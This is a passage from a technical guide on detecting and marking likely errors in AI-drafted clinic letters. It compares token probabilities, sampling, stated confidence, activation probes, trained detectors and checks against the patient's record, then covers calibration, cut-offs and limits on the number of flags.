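| Italian | 0.401 | 0.283 |
| Finnish | 0.455 | 0.486 |
| Chinese | 0.470 | 0.477 |
| Swedish | 0.397 | 0.537 |

In English the method barely beat a system that marked every character, and in Finnish, Chinese and Swedish it did worse. Its average score over all 14 languages was 0.37, compared with 0.34 for marking everything. Vemula and Krishnamurthy report that noise in the sampled answers caused the method to mark correct text as well.

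Their settings may explain part of the poor result. They sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the answers very similar. A model that would choose "50" one time in ten at a temperature of 1 would choose it about once in 3.6 billion times at 0.1. A larger model and a higher temperature might have given better results.

Teams that looked up facts seem to have had an advantage. In *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Hong, Markchom and colleagues (2025) used two methods, one of which adapted SelfCheckGPT to use external knowledge as well as the model's own, and report an average of 0.53. UCSC's system also retrieved relevant text before looking for errors. A hospital is well placed to do the same because it already has the patient's record.

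The competition is less like clinical review than its name suggests. A system that marks everything gets a score equal to the share of the text that is wrong. That score was about 35% for the average English answer and 54% for the average Swedish one. The annotators also often disagreed about where an error began and ended.

### Asking the model how sure it is

A designer can also ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a number, which works with any model and takes little more computation than writing the draft. Villavicencio and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reason step by step and give a confidence figure from 0% to 100% with its answer. For a more detailed display, they split each answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, and asked for a separate figure for each. For a letter, the prompt could ask for one figure per claim.

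Models tend to be overconfident. Villavicencio and colleagues note that they are often confident even when the answer is wrong, though step-by-step reasoning can help. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that the confidence levels models stated mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. If 35 of the letter's 40 claims have a stated confidence of 95%, the doctor can't tell which of the 35 to check first.

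Those were older models, but some current ones still have high guessing rates in Artificial Analysis' tests, even though the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. Before showing a stated percentage to doctors, a hospital should compare it with the error rate in a sample of its own letters.

A mixed approach is to show the model its own claim, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "True" as the score. This gives a finer scale than round percentages, but it needs access to token probabilities.

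### Which interfaces return token probabilities

In late 2026, most of the strongest commercial models don't offer that access. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none", which switches off reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting. The other models in the table do, but a team that switches off reasoning to get probabilities may get a worse draft.

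| Models | Token log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| Google Gemini 3.x | No |
| Anthropic Claude, through OpenAI's software library (September 2025) | No |
| Open-weight models on a team's own server | Yes, if the server software supports it |

Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but later withdrew them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer describes requests that had worked until that day and then began to fail. Another developer, J_Kvt, asked whether this was a bug in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. According to the reply on Google's forum, the 3.x models no longer return log-probabilities, and this is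 intended.

Anthropic lets developers call Claude through OpenAI's software library, but its September 2025 documentation lists the log-probability field as ignored. According to the same page, each request can return only one answer, so ten samples take ten requests.

Partial access is common too. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user's tests of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's log-probability but failed with a server error when the user requested two or more candidates. A later post reports that GPT-5.4 then returned 20 candidates, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The chosen token's probability is enough for CoCoA, but token entropy and claim-conditioned probability also need the probabilities of alternative tokens. In one of Pawar and colleagues' tests on finance and law questions, using three candidates instead of one raised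 TopK's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.72.

A developer reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another thread on the same forum, that the list of log-probabilities came back empty when the request forced the output into a fixed structure. Software that fills in a form with separate fields for drug, dose and frequency might have the same problem. The only safe way to check is to send a real request with the exact model and settings the team plans to use, and to repeat the test after every update.

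An open-weight model on the hospital's own server gives more control. *Add scores output from TGI*, a discussion of one widely used server program, explains how to get log-probabilities for the output and for a set number of alternatives. The program can also return log-probabilities for the prompt, so a team could feed in a letter from a commercial model and score every token in it. Those scores would show how probable each token is under the open-weight model, which may be uncertain about different tokens than the model that wrote the letter.

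## Scoring text with probes and trained detectors

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own server can save the model's activations as well as its token probabilities, and a probe can use the activations to estimate whether a claim is false. Commercial interfaces for models such as GPT-6, Gemini and Claude don't return activations, so a team that uses those models needs a second model to examine the finished text. The second model can also compare the text with the patient's record, which is often the better method for a clinic letter.

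### Building a linear probe

A language model processes every token through a stack of layers. After each layer the token has a new hidden state, a list of numbers that in the mid-sized model Qwen3-14B has 5,120 entries. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p_i = σ(w · h_i + b).

Here h_i is the hidden state of token i at one chosen layer, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. This is logistic regression with the hidden state as the input.

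Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built such a probe for long answers:

1. **Generate text.** Open-weight models, including Llama-3.3-70B, wrote detailed answers to prompts about scientific topics, famous people, publications and court cases.
2. **Label spans.** Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name, date, citation or other entity in the answers and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. Obeso and colleagues counted the last two as false.
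3. **Record activations.** They saved each token's hidden state at a layer 95% of the way through the model.
4. **Fit the weights.** Tokens inside an entity counted ten times as much as other tokens. As training went on, the emphasis moved from every token in an entity to the highest-scoring one, because in "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.
5. **Run the probe.** The software applies the formula to each new token, and an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

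The model computes its hidden states anyway, so scoring them with a probe adds almost no delay. An interface could mark doubtful words while the model is still writing.

### Which token and layer to read

Early probes often used the last token of an answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found a stronger signal at the exact answer tokens, which determine whether the answer is right or wrong. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford".

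For Mistral-7B-Instruct, moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia questions and from 0.74 to 0.92 on maths. The gain was smaller for Llama 3 8B on trivia, from 0.81 to 0.83. In the specialist's letter, the equivalent tokens are those of the dose, not the full stop after it. Orgad and colleagues needed another language model to find the exact answer in each response, but taking the highest score in a span, as in step 5, avoids that search.

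The best layer varies more between studies. Orgad and colleagues got their best results in the middle to later layers. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested layers of Qwen3-14B one at a time, and the AUROC peaked at 0.897 at layer 24 of 40, compared with 0.870 to 0.882 in the last five layers. Choosing the wrong layer can therefore lose a little accuracy, but a quick test on held-out examples is enough to find a good one.

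### Results on long answers

The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B, with recall measured at a false-positive rate of 10%. LongFact is a set of prompts that call for long, detailed answers, and HealthBench consists of medical prompts that Obeso and colleagues kept out of training.

| Method | LongFact AUROC | LongFact recall | HealthBench AUROC | HealthBench recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 24% |
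| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 26% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 71% |

The adapters are small trainable additions to the model's layers. They improve detection, but unlike a plain linear probe, they can change what the model writes, so training has to penalise such changes.

A false-positive rate of 10% would produce about four false alarms in a letter with 38 correct claims. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for high-stakes use. When they had the model abstain whenever a score was too high, reducing false answers by a worthwhile amount meant losing about half of the correct ones.

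Probes have less of an advantage on short answers. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy beat the linear probe on trivia questions, 0.94 to 0.92. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that simple measures of output confidence outperformed probes on short factual questions in every model above 410 million parameters. The case for probes is therefore strongest for long text with many claims, where most tokens have nothing to do with whether those claims are true.

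Claude's labels are a weak point. One person rechecked 50 of them and agreed with 84%. In a second test, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling process caught 80.6% of them but also labelled 15.8% of the unchanged entities as false. If only 5% of the entities in a hospital's drafts were wrong, about four in five "false" labels would be on correct entities, so people would have to check those labels.

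Obeso and colleagues' probe also targets the wrong kind of error for a clinic letter. It was trained on claims that conflict with public knowledge, and nothing on the web contradicts the statement that a patient takes 5 mg of apixaban twice daily, even if the statement is wrong.

### SpanUQ: predicting disagreement between samples

Zhang and colleagues avoided fact-checking by training on how consistently a model makes a claim. For each of 20,000 prompts, the model wrote a main answer and 20 more samples. Claude Opus 4.6 split the main answer into claims and judged whether each sample supported, contradicted or didn't mention each claim. The label for a claim is

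u = contradicting samples / (supporting samples + contradicting samples).

If 12 samples support a claim, four contradict it and four don't mention it, u is 4/16, or 0.25. Unlike the entropy of the samples, u measures whether the samples agree with the draft. But agreement doesn't make a claim true, so u's usefulness as a training label depends on how often the claims the samples contradict are false.

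Five annotators checked 2,000 spans and had to cite an outside source for every judgement. Of the 291 spans with a label of at least 0.5, 77.7% were factually wrong. Of the other 1,709, 8.6% were wrong, typically because the model had made the same mistake in most of its samples. That 8.6% comes to about 147 of the roughly 373 wrong spans, so the labels missed about two in five errors before Zhang and colleagues trained anything on them.

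SpanUQ is a trained network with about 24 million parameters. It takes hidden states from three neighbouring layers, finds where each claim begins and ends, and predicts the claim's consistency label without sampling. It adds less than 3% to the model's running time. Across five models, its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.94, compared with 0.57 to 0.60 for token entropy. These figures measure how well SpanUQ reproduces the consistency labels, so they don't count errors the labels missed.

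The annotators' judgements are a harder test. Overall, 18.6% of the spans were wrong. When Zhang and colleagues removed the 20% of spans with the highest predicted uncertainty, the error rate among the rest fell to 10.5%. This implies that a reviewer who checked only the removed spans would find about 55% of the errors, and that about half of the spans checked would be wrong. Checking the same number of spans would find about 35% of the errors if they were chosen by token entropy, and 20% if they were chosen at random.

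SpanUQ needs a new predictor for each model. Training one takes 3 to 9 hours on a single graphics processor, but generating and judging the samples takes far more computation. A hospital would have to repeat this work whenever it replaced the drafting model.

### Detectors that examine only the text

A text detector is a separate model, so it can examine drafts from any system, including a closed one. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenHD, which takes a question and an answer and scores every token in the answer. Four language models marked the errors in about 49,000 maths solutions, written mainly by GPT-4o mini. Min and colleagues combined the marks, giving more weight to the more accurate markers, and trained small Qwen3 models to reproduce the combined marks.

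They measured accuracy as token-level F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). The figures below are for incorrect solutions to problems in Math-500, a standard test set.

| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| TokenHD, 0.6 billion parameters | 64 |
| TokenHD, 8 billion parameters | 65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47 |
| QwQ-32B | 55 |
| o4-mini | 71 |

The smallest TokenHD did better than two of the much larger models that had supplied its training labels. On solutions with no errors, the 8-billion-parameter version left 98.7% of tokens unmarked. GPT-5 and o3 provided the reference marks. Human raters scored these marks an average of 4.63 out of 5 for maths and science.

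TokenHD's AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 was measured only on solutions known to contain an error, so it reflects how well the detector finds the faulty words in a bad solution. It doesn't measure how well the detector tells bad solutions from good ones. A doctor checking a stack of mostly correct letters needs a detector that can do both.

A text detector with no source to check against depends on what it learned in training. *DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,951 pairs of code completions, one correct and one with an invented method, parameter, variable or import. The researchers ran every completion to confirm that only the false ones failed, then had eight commercial models judge them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged both completions correctly in 92.1% of pairs, and the weakest in 52.3%. Even the best scored only 83.4% on invented imports, where detection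 depends on having learned which software packages exist. The researchers chose pairs that had fooled earlier models, so ordinary code should be easier. Running the code is a more reliable check for these errors.

### Comparing the text with its source

If the draft is supposed to follow a source document, the detector can take that document as input too. *SOPO* (2026) defines the task as finding every span that the source contradicts or doesn't support. For the clinic letter, the software would split the text into claims, find the relevant part of the record for each one, and have a model classify the claim as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence. It would then map each label back to the words in the letter.

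This method is suited to catching both of the letter's wrong claims, the apixaban dose and the statement about bleeding. Finding the missing blood test would take a second comparison, which looks for items in the record that the letter omits. The method also relies on the record being correct, so if the patient's dose went up last week and nobody updated the medication list, the detector will flag a correct line.

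Some detectors return only a score or a marked span. The system in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) also returns the passage each verdict is based on, so the doctor wouldn't have to search the record for it.

*SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of detector on the same texts. The summaries below come from RAGTruth, a collection in which experts marked unsupported content. The answers are Qwen3-4B's responses to questions about passages in SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test. The figures are AUROCs for whole responses.

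| Detector | Summaries | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | – | 0.67 |
| Best probe | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Best small text classifier | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, with instructions only | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for the task | 0.92 | 0.87 |

A small model trained to compare text with its source did best on both tests. GPT-5.4 mini came close on the answers without any training examples, so a team with no labelled data could reasonably start with a commercial model. (A 2026 experiment described in the section on highlighting used a GPT-5 detector.) The probes clearly beat the small classifiers on summaries, which suggests that activations contain information about whether a text follows its source, and that probes can use it if their training labels cover that.

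Differences were smaller when the detectors had to mark the exact characters. On the English part of PsiloQA, a set of answers with marked errors, the trained Qwen3-4B reached an F1 of 75, the best probe 73 and GPT-5.4 mini 72. Qwen3-4B scored zero without training. About half of the characters in that test seem to be in false spans, so marking every character would score about 68.

Training matters even more for unusual sources. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to check text against code, software output and structured documents. It reached an F1 of 0.60 on code, compared with 0.17 for an earlier detector, LettuceDetect-large, and 0.22 for the best language model not trained for the task. The researchers made the test by planting errors in correct answers. If they planted errors in the training data the same way, the model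 may be worse at finding real mistakes.

### When the activations are closed

A team that drafts with a closed model can't probe that model, but the team can run the finished text through an open-weight model and probe that one instead. Parchiev and colleagues did this for the RAGTruth summaries. Obeso and colleagues tested this with five models and found that a probe on one model usually detected errors in another model's text almost as well as in the first model's own text, with an AUROC 0.02 to 0.04 lower.

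The probes performed worse on text from larger models, possibly because a small model lacks the information needed to identify what a large one got right. A hospital would normally face this problem, because a large commercial model would write the letters and a smaller open one would check them.

Parchiev and colleagues left entropy out of the summary test because a second model's uncertainty poorly matches that of the model that wrote the text.

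With a closed model, the only practical detection methods are sampling the model, asking it, or running a second model on the finished text. The second model has to process the letter anyway, so it makes sense to give it the record as well.

*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) runs a model over the text with and without the source documents and compares the hidden states. If removing the patient's record hardly changes the hidden states at "5 mg", the dose may have come from the model's training rather than the record. The method also tracks information that passes through earlier tokens, because a word may depend on the record only indirectly.

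### How well detectors transfer

A detector that works on trivia may fail on clinic letters. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but they rarely beat a simple measure based on the model's output scores, which needs no training. The probes transferred mainly between tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

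Probes can learn shortcuts. If wrong answers in the training data tend to be longer, a probe can score well by detecting length, then fail on text where length is unrelated to correctness. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) removed such shortcuts by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether that word was accurate. Every kind of answer appeared equally often with an accurate word and an inaccurate one, so the probe couldn't rely on the answer's length or style.

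The probes were trained on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested on HaluEval and on PopQA, which asks about obscure topics. For Gemma-2-2b, an ordinary probe's AUROC fell from 0.77 on TriviaQA to 0.65 on HaluEval and 0.54 on PopQA. The balanced probe scored slightly lower on TriviaQA, at 0.76, but fell only to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.65 on PopQA. Across three small models, the balanced probe transferred better than the ordinary one in five of six tests, although it scored only 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, which may explain part of the gap.

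Training on text that resembles the final use seems to help more. Obeso and colleagues' probes lost less than 0.05 in AUROC when trained on long answers and tested on short ones, but about 0.10 when trained on short answers and tested on long ones. A hospital should therefore train on whole letters, even though single questions are much easier to label.

TokenHD had similar trouble. Its F1 fell from 65 on maths to 49 on programming problems, and to 22 when the code came from Gemini 2.0 Flash. After Min and colleagues added code and text from Gemini to the training data, the two code scores rose to 74 and 68. But the score on Gemini's maths solutions only rose from 41 to 42, so training on examples from a new model doesn't always solve the problem.

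### What a probe can and cannot pick up

A probe can only use information that the model's activations contain. Orgad and colleagues asked models each question 30 times and sorted the questions by how the answers varied. Probes recognised questions that the models answered in many different ways with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but the AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions that mostly got the same wrong answer. The apixaban error could well be of this second kind, because the model may write the usual dose every time.

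A probe trained on invented entities may also miss errors that combine real details wrongly, such as a letter that attributes one patient's operation to another but contains no invented name or date. Zhang and colleagues saw the reverse problem with SpanUQ, which correctly scored an actor's appearance in a film as certain but gave a high uncertainty score to a correct statement about the actor's role in it.

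*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compared several families of detectors using Llama 3.1 8B and found that none was best on every test. Methods based on activations or uncertainty did well on multi-step maths, while methods that check against evidence were highly competitive when the test supplied a reference.

### Comparing the signals

| Signal | Access needed | Cost | Delay | Reported AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
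| Token entropy | Token probabilities | Almost none | Almost none | 0.71 on long answers; 0.67 on SQuAD answers |
| Semantic entropy | Several sampled texts | Often ten or more extra drafts | Time to generate and compare them | 0.71 on long answers |
| Linear probe | Activations | Labelled text for training | Almost none | 0.87 on long answers |
| SpanUQ | Activations | 20 samples per training prompt, then 3–9 GPU-hours | Under 3% | 0.91–0.94 against its own labels |
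| Probe on a second model | Draft text | Labelled text and a second model | One extra pass | 0.83 on summaries |
| TokenHD | Draft text | Labelled text and a small model | One extra pass | 0.87–0.90 within wrong maths solutions |
| Source comparison, trained | Draft and source | Labelled text and a small model | Time to process draft and source | 0.92 on summaries; 0.87 on SQuAD answers |
| Source comparison, instructions only | Draft and source | A fee for each draft | Time for a second model to respond | 0.82 on summaries; 0.85 on SQuAD answers |

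Only figures from the same test are directly comparable. On long answers, the probe clearly beat both kinds of entropy. On SQuAD answers, both kinds of source comparison beat the probe, which beat entropy.

Even the best source-comparing detector would raise many false alarms in a clinic. Its AUROC of 0.92 was for whole summaries. If it achieved the same on single claims, and under the bell-curve assumption used for the sampling scores, it would find about 76% of wrong claims at a false-positive rate of 10%. About 29% of its flags would be correct if 5% of claims were wrong, and about 3.7% if 0.5% were wrong. With 5% of claims wrong, a stricter cut-off with a false-positive rate of 1% would raise the share of correct flags to about 66%, but the detector would find only 37% of the wrong claims.

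## Turning scores into marked spans

A detector produces a number for each token or claim, and the software still has to decide which words to mark. This usually takes five steps:

1. Cut the text into claims.
2. Combine the token scores in each claim into one score.
3. Calibrate that score on labelled drafts from the place where reviewers will use it.
4. Set a cut-off above which a claim gets a flag.
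5. Limit the number of flags per page.

A detector that compares each claim with the patient's record gives one score per claim, so it doesn't need step 2.

### Cutting the text into claims

The quickest method skips the first step. Min and colleagues apply a cut-off of 0.5 to each token's score and join neighbouring flagged tokens into a span. With token probabilities, this tends to produce fragments. For example, the software might mark only the "2" in "2.5".

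Sentences are easy to find, but many contain several claims. Zhang and colleagues tested several ways of dividing a text against a reference set of claims. Splitting at sentence boundaries gave 85% precision but found only 48% of the claims. Short overlapping windows found 93% of the claims, but with 42% precision. SpanUQ's trained detector found 97% with 86% precision, although it had an advantage because its training data came from the same process as the reference set.

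A team without such a detector can ask a language model to list the claims and quote the words that express each one. The software must then check that the quoted words occur in the draft. Min and colleagues found that models sometimes paraphrased or expanded the passages they were supposed to quote. They used further prompts to match these passages to the original text, which worked for about 98%.

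Claims can also overlap. "Apixaban 5 mg twice daily for atrial fibrillation" contains one claim about the dose and another about why the drug is given, and both include the drug's name. So the software needs a rule for words that belong to two flagged claims, such as merging the marks.

### Combining token scores

Suppose the model writes the dosing phrase "5 mg twice daily" as four tokens, with probabilities of 0.55, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.99. The phrase's score depends heavily on how the software combines them:

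| Rule | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.55 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Minimum | Lowest of the four | 0.55 |
| Geometric mean | Fourth root of the product | 0.84 |
| Arithmetic mean | Sum divided by four | 0.87 |

If the software flags phrases with a confidence below 0.7, it will flag the doubtful dose using the product or the minimum, but not using either average. The longer the phrase, the less one doubtful token lowers its average. With six more tokens at 0.99, the geometric mean rises to 0.93.

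The product has the opposite problem, because it falls with every extra token. A phrase of thirteen tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, also scores 0.51, even though none of them is especially doubtful. The minimum doesn't fall with every token, but a longer text is more likely to include a rare but correct word that lowers it. Entropy scores can be combined by similar rules, and *HD-NDEs* (2025) gives formulas for the maximum and the average of both measures.

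In *Lowest Span Confidence*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested how many neighbouring words to average confidence over. They calculated a confidence for each word, averaged it over each window of neighbouring words, and used the lowest average as the score for the whole response. The table shows the AUROC on short answers to questions, averaged over four models, and on 899 longer responses from RAGTruth.

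| Window | Short answers | Longer responses |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Two words | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Five words | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Sentence | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The least confident word is a good signal in a short answer but worse than guessing in a longer text. Even averaging confidence over each sentence scored only 0.54 on RAGTruth's summaries, compared with 0.83 for the best probe on summaries from the same collection.

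Token probabilities were also poor at locating errors. In the 411 responses with errors, the least likely pair of words overlapped an error marked by people only 14% of the time, and the single least likely token did so 1% of the time. One response included unsupported instructions for baking hard-boiled eggs, but the model assigned them such high probabilities that the response ranked among the least suspicious.

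These scores covered whole responses. In a single claim of perhaps ten tokens, the minimum is less likely to come from an irrelevant word, which is a good reason to split the text into claims before combining the scores. A team can also weight tokens by how rare a word is or what type of entity it names, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. *HalluEntity* (2025) tested methods on 18,785 labelled entities in biographies written by ChatGPT. Plain token probability and entropy flagged too many entities, while methods that accounted for context did better overall.

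Averaging can still help when a model reasons step by step before answering. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on three sets of maths problems. In all 15 combinations of model and problem set, the average probability over the reasoning and the answer was better calibrated than the average over the answer alone. Reviewers could use this score to identify doubtful answers, but not to locate the doubtful words within them.

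### Calibrating on local drafts

A confidence of 0.55 doesn't mean that the dose has a 45% chance of being wrong. To turn scores into probabilities, a team needs a set of claims that people have labelled as right or wrong. Platt scaling, one common method, fits two numbers, a and b, to those labels:

p = σ(a · ln(s / (1 − s)) + b),

where s is the raw score for error, p is the calibrated probability of error and σ is the function that the linear probe also uses. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that drops b and adjusts only the slope.

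The constant b matters when errors are rare. Suppose someone trained a detector on equal numbers of right and wrong claims, and its scores are well calibrated for that mixture. In letters where 5% of claims are wrong, the right correction is a = 1 and b = −2.94. A score of 50% then becomes 5%, and 90% becomes 32%. Temperature scaling can't do this, because it leaves a score of 50% unchanged.

Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down as the raw score rises, so it can correct more irregular errors. Histogram binning sorts the scores into ranges and replaces each score with the error rate in its range. In tests on AI code revision, *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that both performed about as well as Platt scaling, while temperature scaling was generally ineffective.

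As *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) explains, Platt scaling with a positive slope leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the software can flag the same claims as before by adjusting the cut-off. Calibration matters when the interface shows a percentage or when a team sets the cut-off according to how serious each kind of mistake would be.

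Ma and colleagues got large improvements from as few as 50 labelled answers, but they needed more examples on easier problems than on the hardest ones. When a model is usually right, a small random sample contains few of the confident errors that calibration has to correct. This problem would be severe in a clinic. If 0.5% of claims are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 78% chance of containing no errors. To collect 50 wrong claims, the clinic would have to check about 10,000 claims, or 250 letters of 40 claims each, compared with 25 letters if 5% of claims were wrong.

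One way to reduce the work is to label every high-scoring claim and one in twenty of the rest, then count each claim in the second group twenty times. Without that weighting, errors would look far more common than they are.

### Checking the calibration

A reliability diagram groups claims by their stated probability and plots the observed error rate in each group. For well-calibrated scores, the points lie close to the diagonal. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE):

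ECE = Σ_k (n_k / N) · |e_k − p_k|,

where n_k is the number of claims in group k, N is the total, e_k is the observed error rate and p_k is the average stated probability.

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), Platt scaling reduced one trained detector's expected calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006. The detector had been under-confident, partly because its training gave less weight to correct answers. The paper calls under-confidence the safer error when answers are either reviewed or fully automated, because it sends borderline answers to a person. But in a draft that a doctor reads anyway, it produces extra false flags.

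ECE can be low despite a serious problem when errors are rare. Suppose 950 of 1,000 claims have a stated error probability of 2%, and 2% of them are wrong. The other 50 have a stated probability of 90%, but only 22 of them are wrong. The ECE is 0.023, although 90% is about twice the true error rate for the claims the doctor will see flagged. The team should check the highest-scoring group separately. Software that gave every claim a 5% chance of error would have an ECE of zero if 5% of the claims were wrong, but it would be useless for choosing which claims to flag.

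### Choosing a cut-off

The specialist's letter has 40 claims, two of them wrong. The table compares two cut-offs. The loose one has 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, and the strict one has 60% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. The counts are averages over many letters like this one. Both settings are slightly optimistic, since they require an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 under the bell-curve assumption.

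| | Loose cut-off | Strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Correct claims flagged | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Total flags | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Precision if 5% of claims are wrong | 30% | 61% |
| Precision if 1% are wrong | 7.5% | 23% |
| Precision if 0.5% are wrong | 3.9% | 13% |

The loose cut-off catches 0.4 more errors per letter and adds about three false flags. It is worth using if missing an error is at least 7.6 times as bad as showing a false flag. If only 1% of claims are wrong, it catches 0.08 more errors per letter and still adds about three false flags, so missing an error has to be at least 40 times as bad.

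The trade-off is easier to judge when measured in time. If the doctor spends 30 seconds on each false flag, the loose cut-off adds about four minutes of checking for each additional error it catches at the 5% error rate, and about 40 minutes at 0.5%. Four minutes seems worth spending to prevent a wrong dose of a blood thinner, but 40 minutes per error may be better spent checking every dose against the record.

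With calibrated scores, a team can calculate the cut-off directly. If M is the cost of a missed error and F the cost of a false flag, the software should flag a claim when its probability of error is above

F / (F + M).

If missing an error is 19 times as bad as marking a correct span, the cut-off is a 5% chance of error. Different kinds of claims can have different cut-offs. The cut-off would be 1% for a dose, where a missed error might be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and 10% for a clinic's opening hours, where it might be nine times as bad.

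This calculation assumes that the doctor checks every flag and misses every unflagged error. If the doctor would find 60% of the unflagged errors anyway, a flag prevents only 40% as much harm, and the ratio that justifies the loose cut-off rises from 7.6 to 19. But with the strict cut-off, a doctor who reads only the flagged claims can find at most 60% of the errors, which would be no better than working without flags. The harm counted for a false flag should also include its effect on how the doctor responds to later flags (see the section on alarm fatigue).

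Recall measured on only a few errors is uncertain. If the software flags 40 of 50 wrong claims in a test, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its recall runs from 66% to 90%. If it flags 8 of 10, the interval runs from 44% to 97%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends setting conservative thresholds with such intervals, computed on a large enough set of examples held back from training.

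As another check, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) suggests recalculating the threshold on many random resamples of the data. A hospital should resample whole letters, because claims in the same letter often share problems. If the threshold changes a lot between resamples, the hospital needs more labelled letters.

### Limiting the number of flags

A cut-off controls the average number of flags, but individual letters will vary. If false flags occur independently, a letter with 40 correct claims has a 45% chance of having no flags at the strict cut-off, but only a 1.5% chance at the loose one. Nearly every letter would therefore appear to contain errors at the loose cut-off.

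A designer can set a maximum, such as three flags per page, and flag the claims with the highest expected harm. The maximum should apply only to claims that pass the cut-off, because software that always marks the three most doubtful claims will put three false flags on a page with no errors.

A fixed maximum number of flags can also hide that a draft is badly wrong. If 15 claims in a letter pass the cut-off, the software may have used the wrong patient's record, and showing only three flags would make the letter look ordinary. A message that the whole letter needs checking would be better than the flags.

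Researchers sometimes choose a cut-off by how much text it marks. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2024) flagged tokens with a probability below 0.694 so that two kinds of highlighting would cover about the same number of characters. This made the comparison fairer, but 0.694 has no special meaning for other models or texts. Programmers in the study wanted to control the cut-off themselves. If hospital users had that control, a minimum set of flags for high-risk claims would prevent a busy user from switching off the most important ones.

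### How much text to mark

Annotation guides are a useful starting point for deciding where a mark should begin and end. The clinical guide in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) tells annotators to label the smallest continuous span that specifies the error. A good test is to find the fewest words that need replacing to make the statement correct and grammatical. Each span should contain only one error, so two drugs that the patient never received get separate labels. If the patient had a different procedure from the one named, the label covers only the procedure's name. If the patient had no procedure, the label also covers "performed", because no replacement name would make the statement true.

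Translation guides can be less strict. Under the instructions in *Pearmut* (2026), a tool for evaluating translations, annotators only need to mark the general area of an error. They still mark each error separately, and they use a "[missing]" tag at the end of a sentence for omitted content.

People often disagree about exactly where an error starts and ends. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), agreement between people marking translation errors reached an F1 of at most 0.51 for overlapping spans and 0.43 for characters. *MisSpans* (2026) found much higher agreement on false statements in news stories when annotators' spans didn't have to match exactly. *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026) reports that annotators looking for unsupported claims in research papers sometimes found the same problem but marked different amounts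 of text. A detector that misses a boundary by a word may therefore be as good as a person, and a test should count a mark as correct if it leads the reviewer to the right claim.

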